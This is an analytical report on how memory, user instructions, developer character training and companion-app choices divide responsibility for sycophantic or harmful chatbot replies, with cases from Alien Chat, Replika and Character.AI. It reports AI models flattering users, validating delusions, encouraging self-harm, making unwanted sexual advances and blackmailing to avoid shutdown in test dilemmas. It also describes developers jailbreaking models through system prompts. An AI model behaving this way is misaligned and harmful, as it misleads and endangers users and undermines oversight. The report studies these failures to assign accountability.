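Two control experiments show how much of the sycophancy comes from memory. Without any memories, five of the models still failed about 30% of the sycophancy questions on average. That may be an overestimate, because the judge could see the memories even when the model could not, and may have mistaken answers that matched them by coincidence for deference. When the researchers instead gave models memories from a different sample, sycophancy failure rates fell from 59–100% across models to 6–42%. The content of the memories clearly made a large difference, at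 least on these questions, which were chosen to reveal such an effect.

The other figure, a 25-fold increase in sycophancy, comes from *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026), which compares two ways of giving the same conversation to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each conversation, a simulated user defends a mistaken view and a simulated assistant politely corrects it. The model then answers a multiple-choice question on which the user's view supports a wrong answer. The researchers counted how often the model switched to the user's answer on questions it had answered correctly with no context.

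Sonnet 4.6 switched its answer on 1.6% of the moral questions when it read the whole conversation, and on 40.2% when it read only the notes that Mem0, a commercial memory system, had extracted from that conversation. On scientific and medical questions, the rate rose only from 3.0% to 6.8%. The roughly 25-fold increase on moral questions is so large mainly because the starting rate was so low. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, went from 16.2% to 69.8% on the moral questions, which is only about a fourfold increase but a larger rise in percentage points (53.6, compared with 38.6 for Sonnet).

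The likely cause is that Mem0 kept the misconception the user supplied and dropped the correction that would have countered it. With Mem0, the sycophancy rate on moral questions was nearly the same whether the assistant in the conversation had agreed with the user (43.7%) or firmly disagreed (42.1%). The rate was 6.9% when the user eventually admitted the mistake.

A full conversation can also lower accuracy. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked factual questions after dialogues in which the user had said something misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74.3% correctly with no memory, 61.7% with the full dialogue, and between 56.3% and 63.4% with seven different memory systems. Here most of the loss came from including the user's remarks in any form. The conversations in the two studies differed, and a full transcript probably helps most when it contains a correction.

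### Telling the model to use memories carefully

A sentence from the deployer can make a model more sycophantic, so another might make it less so. Pulipaka and colleagues tested an instruction telling five models to separate relevant memories from irrelevant ones and never to treat the user's beliefs as fact. It struck a better balance than an instruction to ignore memories by default, which also made the models miss information they needed. But most of the benefit came from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the other three models remained highly sycophantic.

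Xiang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate. With the full dialogue in view, its accuracy rose by 31.6 points on questions where a memory conflicted with the evidence. On questions that called for personal information, accuracy fell by 13 to 21 points across the settings they tested. Asking the model "Are you sure?" lowered average accuracy by 10 to 28 points, apparently because the model became more committed to the answer memory had suggested.

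Changing the memory system reduced sycophancy more than adding a warning did. In Bensal and colleagues' tests on moral questions, a caution that memories might be misconceptions reduced Mem0's sycophancy rate from 41.0% to 26.5%. Replacing its notes with a prose summary of both sides of the conversation reduced the rate to 12.8%, without lowering performance on a separate recall test. The researchers do not recommend this fix for real products, because it has no way to update old summaries. Only the deployer can change how a product extracts memories, although a user can add a caution to custom instructions.

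### Dividing an effect between two parts

Once a replay test has produced rates, an investigator may want to work out how much the instructions and the memory each contributed. In an example with invented numbers, a user has written "Back my decisions and don't lecture me" in his custom instructions, and the memory includes the fact that he has stopped taking a prescribed medicine. The investigator runs his latest message 2,000 times under each of four conditions.

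| Memory | Custom instructions | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Removed | 2% |
| Present | Removed | 9% |
| Removed | Present | 12% |
| Present | Present | 41% |

The two parts together add 39 points to the 2% baseline. Memory's contribution depends on which part the investigator adds first. If memory comes first, it raises the rate from 2% to 9%, or 7 points. If the instructions are already there, it raises the rate from 12% to 41%, or 29 points. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages a part's added effect over every possible order:

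- Memory: ½ × [(9 − 2) + (41 − 12)] = 18 points
- Custom instructions: ½ × [(12 − 2) + (41 − 9)] = 21 points

The shares add up to the full 39 points, but on their own the two parts would add only 7 and 10 points, or 17 in all. The other 22 points appear only when the model has both the information about the medicine and the instruction to support the user's decisions. The Shapley value splits these equally between the two parts.

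The three-point gap between memory alone and instructions alone has a margin of error of about two points with 2,000 runs per condition. With 100 runs per condition, the margin would be more than eight points, and the investigator could not tell whether memory or instructions alone had the larger effect.

Bensal and colleagues' results allow the same calculation with real data. On the moral questions, the sycophancy rate was 12.6% when models read the original chat with minimal added wording. It was 21.4% when the chat came with the wording normally used for memories, 27.7% when extracted memories came with minimal wording, and 31.2% with both the extracted memories and the memory wording. Averaged over the two orders in which these changes can be added, extraction accounts for about 12 percentage points of the increase and the wording for about 6. In this case, the two changes together add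 less than the sum of their separate effects. The simulated user chose neither the extraction nor the wording.

### Why the shares do not settle blame

The 18 points in the invented result come from a block of text that several parties may have written, so the result does not mean 21 parts user and 18 parts company. The note about the medicine might be something the user asked the product to save, something he mentioned once in passing, or something the product inferred wrongly. The replay test gives the same number in all three cases.

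The shares also depend on how the investigator counts the parts. Suppose the memory consists of two entries and has an effect only when both are present. If the investigator counts each entry as a separate part, the 22 points divide three ways, and the share for the custom instructions falls from 21 points to about 17, even though nobody acted differently.

The shares also do not show what caused a particular reply. Removing the memory lowers the rate from 41% to 12%, so at least 71% of the harmful replies depended on the memory. By the same reasoning, at least 78% depended on the instructions. These figures add up to more than 100% because many of the replies depended on both.

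The calculation leaves out the developer's contribution because the same model produced the replies in all four conditions. If another model gave harmful replies only 3% of the time with both parts present, nearly the whole increase would also depend on which model the deployer chose and how the developer had trained it. Deleting text also cannot measure the effect of a safeguard that the deployer never added, but the investigator could add one and run the message again.

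The four rates don't measure what each party knew or could reasonably have done. Asking a chatbot not to lecture is an ordinary request, and a note about medicine is often useful. If the deployer had run this test before launch and seen the 41%, it would deserve much of the blame for the combination, even though each part looked fairly safe alone. If the user had added his instruction to get around a refusal, he would deserve more of the blame, but his instruction's share would still be 21 points.

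## What the developer's character training can hold in place

A replay test can show that another model would have answered the same text better, but not whether the developer could have trained its own model to do so, or whether the better behavior would have lasted through months of a user's instructions and conversation. Both depend on character training, in which a developer tries to give a model lasting traits and values. This training has to prevent persona drift, in which a model moves away from its trained character over a long conversation or when given a role.

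### From a written description to a trained character

In pretraining, developers train a model to continue text from an enormous collection of documents, and it learns to continue a villain's speech as readily as a doctor's. Later training makes one character, a helpful assistant, the default.

Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) is an early company account of this later training, and it describes Claude 3. Anthropic wrote a list of traits in the first person, such as "I don't just say what I think [people] want to hear". The list also included the statement that Claude can't develop deep or lasting feelings for people. Claude then wrote messages that a user might send about each trait, wrote several answers to each message, and ranked the answers by how well they fit the trait. Anthropic used the rankings to train a preference model, which could then score new answers during further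 training. Anthropic wanted to nudge Claude's general behavior without having it treat the traits as rules it could never break.

The large companies don't publish their full methods. The first open version came from Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*. They gave three small models 11 different personas, including a sarcastic, a loving and a malicious one, in four steps:

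1. The researchers write about ten first-person statements that describe the persona.
2. A stronger model reads the description and answers a set of prompts in character, while the model in training answers the same prompts without it. Preference training then adjusts the weights so that the in-character answers become more likely and the others less likely.
3. The model writes 10,000 texts about itself, such as an encyclopedia-style biography, and holds 2,000 conversations with itself. The researchers train it further on these.
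4. To evaluate the result, they tell the model to adopt one of two traits without revealing which, and a judge model works out its choice. Some 25,000 choices produce a ranking of about 150 traits, which shows what the training encouraged and what it suppressed.

Maiya and colleagues then tried to break the personas. They told each model to drop any role-play and answer naturally, and checked whether a classifier could still identify the persona. Personas that existed only in a system prompt broke easily, while the trained ones held up best on average. In another test, the original model wrote an ordinary first reply, and the trained model answered the follow-up "Tell me more." On a scale where 1 means perfect identification, the classifier scored between 0.86 and 0.95 for the three fully trained models, and between 0.66 and 0.84 for models trained without the third step.

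Training can hold a character in place against a contrary instruction, or against one out-of-character reply in the history. That is much less pressure than Ayrin put on ChatGPT. The models were also small, and the tests pushed them back toward an ordinary assistant rather than toward a possessive boyfriend. The method isn't limited to good characters, since it was also used to train the malicious persona.

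*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes three main stages in Anthropic's more recent training. The model first trains on documents about its intended character, including fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. It then trains on demonstrations of good answers to hard questions, and finally through reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring behavior more likely. The written description of the intended character is now a long public document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes itself as crucial to the training.

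Kutasov and colleagues tested these methods on fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for example, blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples worked equally well, even though in these the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. This is encouraging for user-shaped personas, because a developer can't train on each one and has to rely on good behavior carrying over from other examples.

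Less encouragingly, in one of their dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model partly detached from its trained character and fell back on expectations about fictional AIs from pretraining. The test involved research sabotage, not companionship, and the model is now old. But renaming the chatbot is usually among the first things people do when they make a persona.

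### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Training can also make every user's persona worse at once. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company had recognized the problem by Sunday, April 27. It changed the system prompt that night and began a rollback on Monday that took about a day.

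OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The company had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

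The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Although OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, none of its pre-release tests measured it. The company released the update anyway and later called this "the wrong call". It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let personality problems block a launch.

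The episode is strong evidence against any general claim that users make their own sycophantic chatbots. A person whose custom instructions had said "be supportive" for months could have received much worse advice that weekend without changing those instructions. The episode also shows that a developer can withdraw a bad character quickly once it decides to.

### Finding a character inside the model

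Drift during a conversation changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes from the text at each layer, but not its weights. Researchers can therefore look for drift in the activations as well as in the model's replies.

The basic tool is the persona vector, a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to find one from a plain-language description of the trait. Researchers prompt the model to show the trait in some replies and suppress it in others, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. They can then estimate how strongly a later reply shows the trait by measuring how far its activations lie along this direction. They can also strengthen or weaken the trait by adding or subtracting a multiple of the vector while the model writes.

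Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, extended this from single traits to whole characters. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Each role answered 240 questions under five different system prompts. The researchers discarded replies that didn't fit the role and averaged the activations for the rest. They did the same for the model's ordinary replies, then calculated:

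Assistant Axis = average for ordinary replies − average across the roles

A reply far toward the positive end comes from something like the default assistant. When Lu and colleagues pushed the three models the other way, the models more readily took on invented human or nonhuman identities. Two of them wrote mystical, theatrical prose when pushed to the extreme.

To see which conversations cause drift, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. Coding and writing help kept the models close to their assistant persona, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved all three far from it. The messages that caused the most drift were much like those people send to AI companions. They disclosed emotional vulnerability, pressed the model to describe its inner experience, or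 asked for a particular literary voice.

The most recent user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the change from its previous reply. Drift therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just said than on momentum, although earlier turns also shape that message. In one example, Qwen 3 32B was playing an information broker who helped with insider trading. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, its activations returned to the normal range, and it refused the next harmful request about half the time.

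A model's distance from the assistant persona only moderately predicts harm. Lu and colleagues found correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 between this distance on one turn and the rate of harmful replies on the next. Angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Replies close to the assistant persona very rarely led to harm.

### Limiting the movement

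Lu and colleagues also tested a safeguard called activation capping, which sets a minimum position along the axis. At each chosen layer, the software makes this adjustment:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along the axis, and τ is the minimum. If v has length 1 and the minimum is 10, the adjustment moves a reply at 6 up to 10 and leaves a reply at 12 unchanged.

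The study tested capping on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, using prompts that told the models to play characters likely to help with harmful requests. With the best settings, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the study's three models, so a 60% reduction would still leave a success rate of roughly 26% to 35%.

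The conversations they replayed are more relevant to companions. In one, a simulated user told Qwen about a growing belief that the two of them were discovering AI consciousness, and said family members were worried. The uncapped model replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." With capping, it hedged and nudged the user toward healthier behavior. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version recognized the suicidal thoughts as signs of serious distress.

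The effect of capping on harmless personas is unknown. Lu and colleagues did not measure whether it spoils fiction or a harmless companion, and requests for a literary voice were among the things that moved models along the axis. They chose the best settings after a search, and other settings lowered the benchmark scores. The minimum they chose was close to the average position of an ordinary assistant reply, so capping probably alters many replies that have not drifted. They tested no leading commercial models, and all the users in the drift experiments were simulated.

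A direction that works in one model may not work in another. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) looked for a direction for giving in when a user pushes back, but initially convincing candidates failed further checks. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) then studied eight models from two families and found such a direction in the larger ones. Failing to find a direction also does not prove that training has removed the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) recovered a direction by borrowing it from a related model after the standard method had missed it.

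### Long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, it might correctly mention a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI also admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. After these disclosures, a developer could hardly call this kind of failure unforeseeable.

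In September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a set of difficult long conversations. In difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the updated GPT-5 complied with OpenAI's policy 97% of the time, up from 50% for the previous version. OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models only at that point.

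By May 2026, OpenAI had also added "safety summaries", short notes about warning signs in earlier chats that the product can use in later ones. Memory can therefore be used to protect users as well as to flatter them. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported a 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm, and 16% in those involving harm to others, but did not give the starting rates. A 50% improvement would be impossible from a base of 95%, so the 95% figure from October must describe an easier or different set of conversations. The company still calls the problem a "difficult, long-term challenge".

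Outside tests also show partial progress. When Moore and colleagues replayed harmful conversations, GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm or violence in 63% of the relevant replies, compared with 25% in the originals, and it facilitated harm in fewer than 1%. But with 100 more earlier messages in the conversation, it was still about four points less likely to discourage harm and about six points more likely to show behaviors such as romantic affection. Longer reasoning made no clear difference. Moore and colleagues also found that Qwen3.5, a Chinese model, often justified harmful replies in its reasoning as fiction or role-play. In one case it wrote that it should not claim to be sentient, but that within the story it was "alive" through the user's love.

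Two other studies found that the kind of conversation matters a great deal. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compared conversations about increasing distress with and without a delusional story. With the story, two open models almost never intervened, even when the user might come to harm, while commercial models stepped in earlier. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) followed conversations in which the user kept pushing for unsafe answers. Safety began to fall around the third or fourth step, then declined more slowly up to the 101st. That design makes it hard to separate the effect of length from that of persistent pressure.

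Drift in tone is common even when nobody is trying to cause it. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) interrupted copies of a long coding session to ask models questions such as what their favorite programming language was, then compared the answers with those given after meaningless text of the same length. On a four-point scale of how assistant-like the answers were, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session. In a September 2026 extension, the drop was 1.2 points for Claude Opus 5 and close to zero for GPT-6, with Claude Fable 5.1 in between.

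A model does no harm by saying it likes Python, and the size of the effect depended heavily on which model judged it. In the larger part of the study, with 57 sessions, judges from five model families disagreed even about the effect's direction. More usefully, the study found that the shift appeared early and did not build up steadily. A reminder of about 78 tokens (roughly 60 words) restored the usual tone in nearly all the models, although other kinds of reminder sometimes worked as well. A deployer can add such a reminder without access to the model's weights or activations.

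### What Anthropic found in ordinary advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) provides the best evidence about how often a current developer's training fails in everyday use. The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. It used an automatic classifier to detect sycophancy, such as agreeing that a partner is "definitely gaslighting" the user after hearing one side, or calling an expensive purchase "a great investment in yourself". Leo's remark about the $200 plan would fit that description well.

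| Conversations seeking guidance | Share with sycophancy |
|---|---|
| All | 9% |
| Spirituality | 38% |
| Relationships | 25% |
| User pushed back | 18% |
| User did not push back | 9% |

Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Anthropic thinks that pushback and a one-sided story make it harder for a model trained to be helpful and empathetic to stay neutral. The study doesn't establish this, because people may push back more in conversations that were already difficult.

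Anthropic turned the patterns it found into invented relationship scenarios. Claude wrote two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the constitution. The company then gave the new models parts of real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and sycophancy also fell across guidance as a whole. Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of the drop came from the new training data, since much else changed between the models. The grader was also one of Anthropic's own models.

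The developer prioritized relationships because they produced the most sycophantic conversations in total, even though the rate was higher for spirituality. This is a sensible way to reduce the overall number, but it means the developer knew that more than a third of conversations about spirituality were sycophantic and chose to concentrate on another domain.

### A defect, or a limit of training?

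One reading is that drift is a known, measurable defect for which the developer is responsible. Developers have publicly acknowledged it and can test for it before release. They can also reduce it, as the progress from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 suggests. The gap between models on identical transcripts is especially damaging to a developer whose model does poorly, because it is hard to call a failure unavoidable when a competitor mostly avoids it. Safeguards outside training can also help. *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that delusion-related language increased over repeated exchanges, but that intervening during the conversation could counteract this.

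On the other reading, no training can keep a model's behavior stable in every context a user may build. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't list and train on every scenario, and every model that Moore and colleagues tested showed some delusion-linked behavior. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found persona vectors in one model after 0.22% of pretraining, and these vectors could still largely steer the finished model. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) proposes that such vectors give access to patterns of behavior already stored in the weights. If that is right, character training makes the assistant the default but leaves the other characters available, and the right text can bring them back.

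The second reading seems correct about perfection, but it excuses less than it might appear to, because most of the contexts in which models fail are ordinary. A developer can expect and test for a new name, an emotional confession, a few hundred messages or a user who argues back. When a model fails under those conditions more often than it would have with better training or a simple safeguard, the developer bears a large share of the responsibility. Its share is smaller when someone has written a text specifically to defeat the training, particularly if other good models also fail on it.

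A good test score isn't conclusive either. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling its blackmail test, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. An investigator should therefore ask how the model behaved in conversations unlike those the developer trained it to handle.

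## What companion app companies decide

A companion app company often rents its model from another firm and cannot retrain it, but it still makes many of the choices that shape a persona before the user types anything. It writes the system prompt and any default persona, and decides what the product remembers and whether the persona can send the first message. It also ranks the characters that new users see, decides how strictly to check ages, sets the filters, and chooses which features cost money.

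The need for paying customers can influence all the other choices. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) describes small companion sites, many run by one person, that make money from users' emotional attachment. They have weak age checks and light moderation. They are also gaining users whom larger platforms have banned, so a strict filter on one app can send its most determined users to an app with hardly any filtering. The people who run these sites can read private chats, which is bad for privacy and makes it harder for them to claim that they didn't know what their personas were saying.

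### Alien Chat

Two people in Shanghai created Alien Chat in May 2023 and marketed it to young people as a source of intimacy, companionship and emotional support. According to Cao (2026), in *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk*, the app had more than 116,000 users by April 2024, when some of them reported it to the authorities. About 24,000 users had paid membership fees, totaling more than 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000). Police detained the pair, and the app stopped operating. In September 2025 a district court convicted both of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* gives them the pseudonyms Wang and Li.

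Wang and Li connected the app to foreign models instead of training their own, and wrote the system prompt, which they revised repeatedly. Zhang (2026), in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*, reports that the court found the prompt included the phrase "explicit sexual content is allowed" and a statement that the model could be unconstrained by morality, ethics or law. Wang's lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, quoted to the South China Morning Post a stronger line that ends "dark topics and explicit sexual content are expected". These may be two translations of the same sentence, but the difference matters because a model told to expect explicit content is more likely to bring it up unasked, while a user may still have to ask for it if the prompt only allows it.

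The court described these changes as training the app to produce obscene content, though they were not training in the technical sense. The distinction matters for dividing responsibility because the foreign developers had supplied the model's weights, and Wang and Li the instructions.

The pair also promoted the app with a ranking of popular characters and a reward scheme for the people who created them, according to Yangtse Evening Post's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026). Their review process covered only the characters' backgrounds, not the messages between users and the model. They never carried out the required security assessment or registered the service.

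User testimony indicated that people had actively induced the obscene replies. In a random sample of 150 paying users, examiners judged 3,618 of 12,495 chats (29%) obscene. These chats came from 141 of the users (94%), so it is hard to blame a few determined people. But the sample excluded the roughly four in five registered users who had not paid, so the figures are a poor guide to how the app responded to people who had not come for sex. They also don't show whether users or the app brought up sex first.

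Zhou argued that Wang had changed the prompt to make the model livelier and better at meeting users' emotional needs. He said that foreign models at the time tended to produce pornographic replies anyway, and that technical experts had supported this point. He also noted that the chats were private, that users had directed them, and that the app had launched before China issued its interim rules on generative AI in July 2023. In his view, a warning would have been enough for a start-up that had not developed the underlying model.

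The court was not persuaded, holding that the two, as industry insiders, knew about the interim rules and had not complied with them. Investigators had concluded that the prompt changes served to make sexual conversations smoother, not to improve performance. The court also cited evidence that the model would not have kept producing obscene content without those changes.

A replay test could check that last finding. Zhou asked for something similar, an experiment to see whether the same prompt would necessarily lead to pornographic content. "Necessarily" is too demanding a standard. A better test would compare the rates of obscene replies with and without the explicit lines, using the 2023 versions of the foreign models. Even a result in Wang's favor would help him only partly, because if he knew that the models tended toward pornography, telling them to expect it was an odd way to build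 an emotional companion.

The appeal court in Shanghai adjourned its first hearing on January 14, 2026, because it wanted to consider expert evidence on the technology. It heard the case again on May 21 and gave its final verdict on December 3. Both sentences stayed the same, but the offense became producing *and disseminating* obscene material for profit. Liu (2026), in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, lists the offenses that the authorities had considered in Wang's case up to that point:

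| Stage | Offense |
|---|---|
| Police detain Wang | Producing obscene material for profit |
| Prosecutors approve the arrest | Producing and disseminating it; illegal use of an information network |
| Police refer the case to prosecutors | Producing it; illegal use of an information network |
| Prosecutors bring the charge | Disseminating it |
| First verdict, September 2025 | Producing it |
| Final verdict, December 2026 | Producing and disseminating it |

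The changes reflect the difficulty of deciding authorship. Someone who produces obscene text is its author, while someone who disseminates it may only be passing on what others wrote. The first court treated Wang and Li as authors and accepted that one-to-one chats lacked the usual features of dissemination. The final verdict treats them as both authors and distributors.

Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, objected that the two had only provided a tool and at most helped users generate pornography. He questioned why the helpers should go to prison when nobody had charged the users. Xu Hao, a lawyer in Beijing, disagreed, telling Cao that the chats may look private but the models and platforms behind them are public.

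A court in Yuyao, in Zhejiang province, has since dealt with a version of Yan's objection. Legal Daily's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) reports on Zheng, a former core AI programmer at a large Chinese games company, who built an erotic chatbot with five others. They rewrote system prompts to jailbreak an existing model, set up character cards that led into sexual scenarios, and added an image generator. The service opened in January 2025 and generated more than 370,000 still images at users' request, but took in only about $24,000. The defense pointed out that users had chosen the characters and typed the instructions. The court answered that users could do so only within a technical framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantive control over the output. The six received sentences of between three years and one month and three years and ten months, and none appealed.

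This reasoning suits the facts in Yuyao, but on its own it would cover too many cases. Every chatbot user types within a framework that some company built, even a user who spends a week getting around the company's filters. The better ground for both convictions is that the defendants deliberately weakened limits set by the model's developer and then charged for the result. The judge in Yuyao, Zhu Zhanglin, said that courts should treat private, on-demand generation differently from mass production and public distribution, and should take into account how easily AI produces large quantities.

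### Replika

Replika gives each user a single companion to name and customize. Its record is almost the reverse of Alien Chat's, because many complaints came from people who said they had not wanted any sexual content. Researchers at Drexel University searched 35,105 negative reviews of the app on the Google Play store and found 800 relevant to sexual harassment by the bot. The reviewers described unsolicited advances, some of which continued after they objected. Some had been looking for a friend or emotional support. Others suspected the advances were a sales tactic, since romantic features required a paid subscription.

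Nobody checked these accounts against chat logs, and negative reviews cannot show how common the behavior was. Some of the reviewers may have flirted first. Still, the product is the most likely common cause when so many people who set out to build different companions describe the same unwanted behavior.

Replika's answer to unwelcome replies was partly that users could train their companion, for example by voting its messages up or down. This gives users some influence, and a person who keeps rewarding sexual messages helps shape what follows. But it is a weak safeguard against harassment, because the user has to receive an unwanted message before she can vote against it, and she cannot see what her vote changes. She also has to correct a default she didn't choose.

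In February 2023 Luka, the company behind Replika, removed erotic role play. Users who had spent months or years building romantic companions found that their companions now turned cold or changed the subject, and many were distressed. The following month, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February 2023. Luka's ability to stop the behavior for everyone at once undercuts the idea that each user was in charge of training a companion. But correcting a persona abruptly can harm users, and here people who had done nothing wrong lost something they valued.

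Also in February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing the data of users in Italy, citing the risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people and the lack of any real age check. In April 2025 it fined the company €5 million. The authority found that Luka had processed the data without a valid legal basis, given users an inadequate privacy notice, and not verified ages despite saying it excluded minors. The fine was for these decisions, which no user could have made for the company, and not for anything a companion had written.

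### Characters that one user writes for another

On Character.AI, the person who writes a character and the person who talks to it are often strangers. For *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected the text that defines 5.76 million of the platform's characters, written by about 338,000 creators. Creators must supply a name and a greeting, and can add a tagline, a description and a fuller definition. Characters are public by default. The company supplies the model and the filters, and displays AI-generated suggestions for starting a chat.

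Creators do part of a deployer's work but have little of a deployer's control. They can write that a character is possessive, but they cannot change the model or its filters. Kieserman and colleagues found that creators experimented to try to learn how their text affected the output, and that some warned in the greeting that they didn't fully control what the character might say.

The person who chats with a character has less control over the starting point than Ayrin had over Leo, but still chooses which character to talk to. A character called "Mafia Boss Fling" had recorded nearly 134 million interactions, and most of the people who opened it probably expected the kind of conversation its name suggests.

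The researchers analyzed the descriptions of 1,468 of the most popular characters and a random sample of 1,000 others.

| What the description includes | Most popular characters | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| A power imbalance | 26% | 16% |
| Unhealthy attachment, such as jealousy or obsession | 18% | 9% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |

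The most popular characters are more often intimate, obsessive and violent than less popular ones. This could reflect what users want, what the company puts in front of them, or both. Characters on a list that Character.AI had curated had a median of about 20,000 interactions, compared with 469 for the others, but the company may have listed characters that were already popular. In either case, creators have no say over how many people their characters reach, while the company has the usage figures and can see what it is promoting.

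These percentages describe what creators asked for, not how the characters behaved. Kieserman and colleagues did not study the chats, and they leave open whether a violent description always makes a violent chatbot. They also read 2,078 posts from Reddit forums about the app. Some people complained that characters had turned sexual without being asked, even in role play about families. One said a character proposed marriage after a single compliment. Complaints that the filters were too strict were much more common, and some users traded tips for getting around them.

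The posters disagreed about who was responsible for a bad reply. Some blamed the company, and others blamed a creator who didn't know how to use the tools. Others suspected the person chatting, as in the question "what did you [do] to make it act like that?" Kieserman and colleagues suggest that people who are used to shaping characters and plots may see themselves as co-creators, even though they get output they did not expect and could not control. This is an interpretation, not something the study measured, and Reddit users are not typical of everyone on the app. It still seems right, because someone can write half of a story without having written, or wanted, the line that upset them.

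A fair division would hold the creator responsible for what the description plainly asks for, the person chatting for where they take the story, and the company for anything that a limit on all characters would have prevented, because only the company can set one. Responsibility can also move between them. Character.AI screens new characters for banned words, but the study's researchers found one described as a "pedophile" and reported it. It was still there several months later. The creator wrote the description and the weak filter let it through, but the company chose to leave the character up after receiving the report.

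Companies can also remove user-created characters altogether. ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew user-created agents from their Doubao and Qwen apps shortly before new Chinese rules on humanlike AI took effect in July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*). This prevents harm from characters that strangers wrote, but it also removes harmless ones.

### Kentucky's complaint against Character.AI

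Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026, and in October disclosed passages that had been blacked out in the original complaint. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes several of these allegations, which no court has ruled on. In one conversation from 2025, the chatbot allegedly called a user who was worried about their weight "a whale" and told them to starve themselves. In another, a user mentioned self-harm, and the chatbot allegedly suggested a way to make it more intense. The complaint says some of the users were children, but it does not give the ages of these two.

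A creator may have written the first character as a bully, or the user may have asked for insults as part of a role play. Either would help explain the word "whale" but do little to excuse advice to starve or self-harm, because a company can allow cruel fictional characters and still block that advice from all of them. If the exchanges happened as alleged, the company was responsible for not blocking the advice, whoever wrote the character.

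The most damaging item may be an email that a user sent to Character.AI's help center in March 2025. The user reported an aggressive chatbot and quoted a reply telling them to throw themselves off a bridge. One complaint doesn't prove that the company knew of a general problem, and a service with 20 million active users must receive many. But Character.AI was already facing the Setzer family's lawsuit, so it had good reason to take such a message seriously. What it did with the email therefore matters more than how the chatbot came to write the reply.

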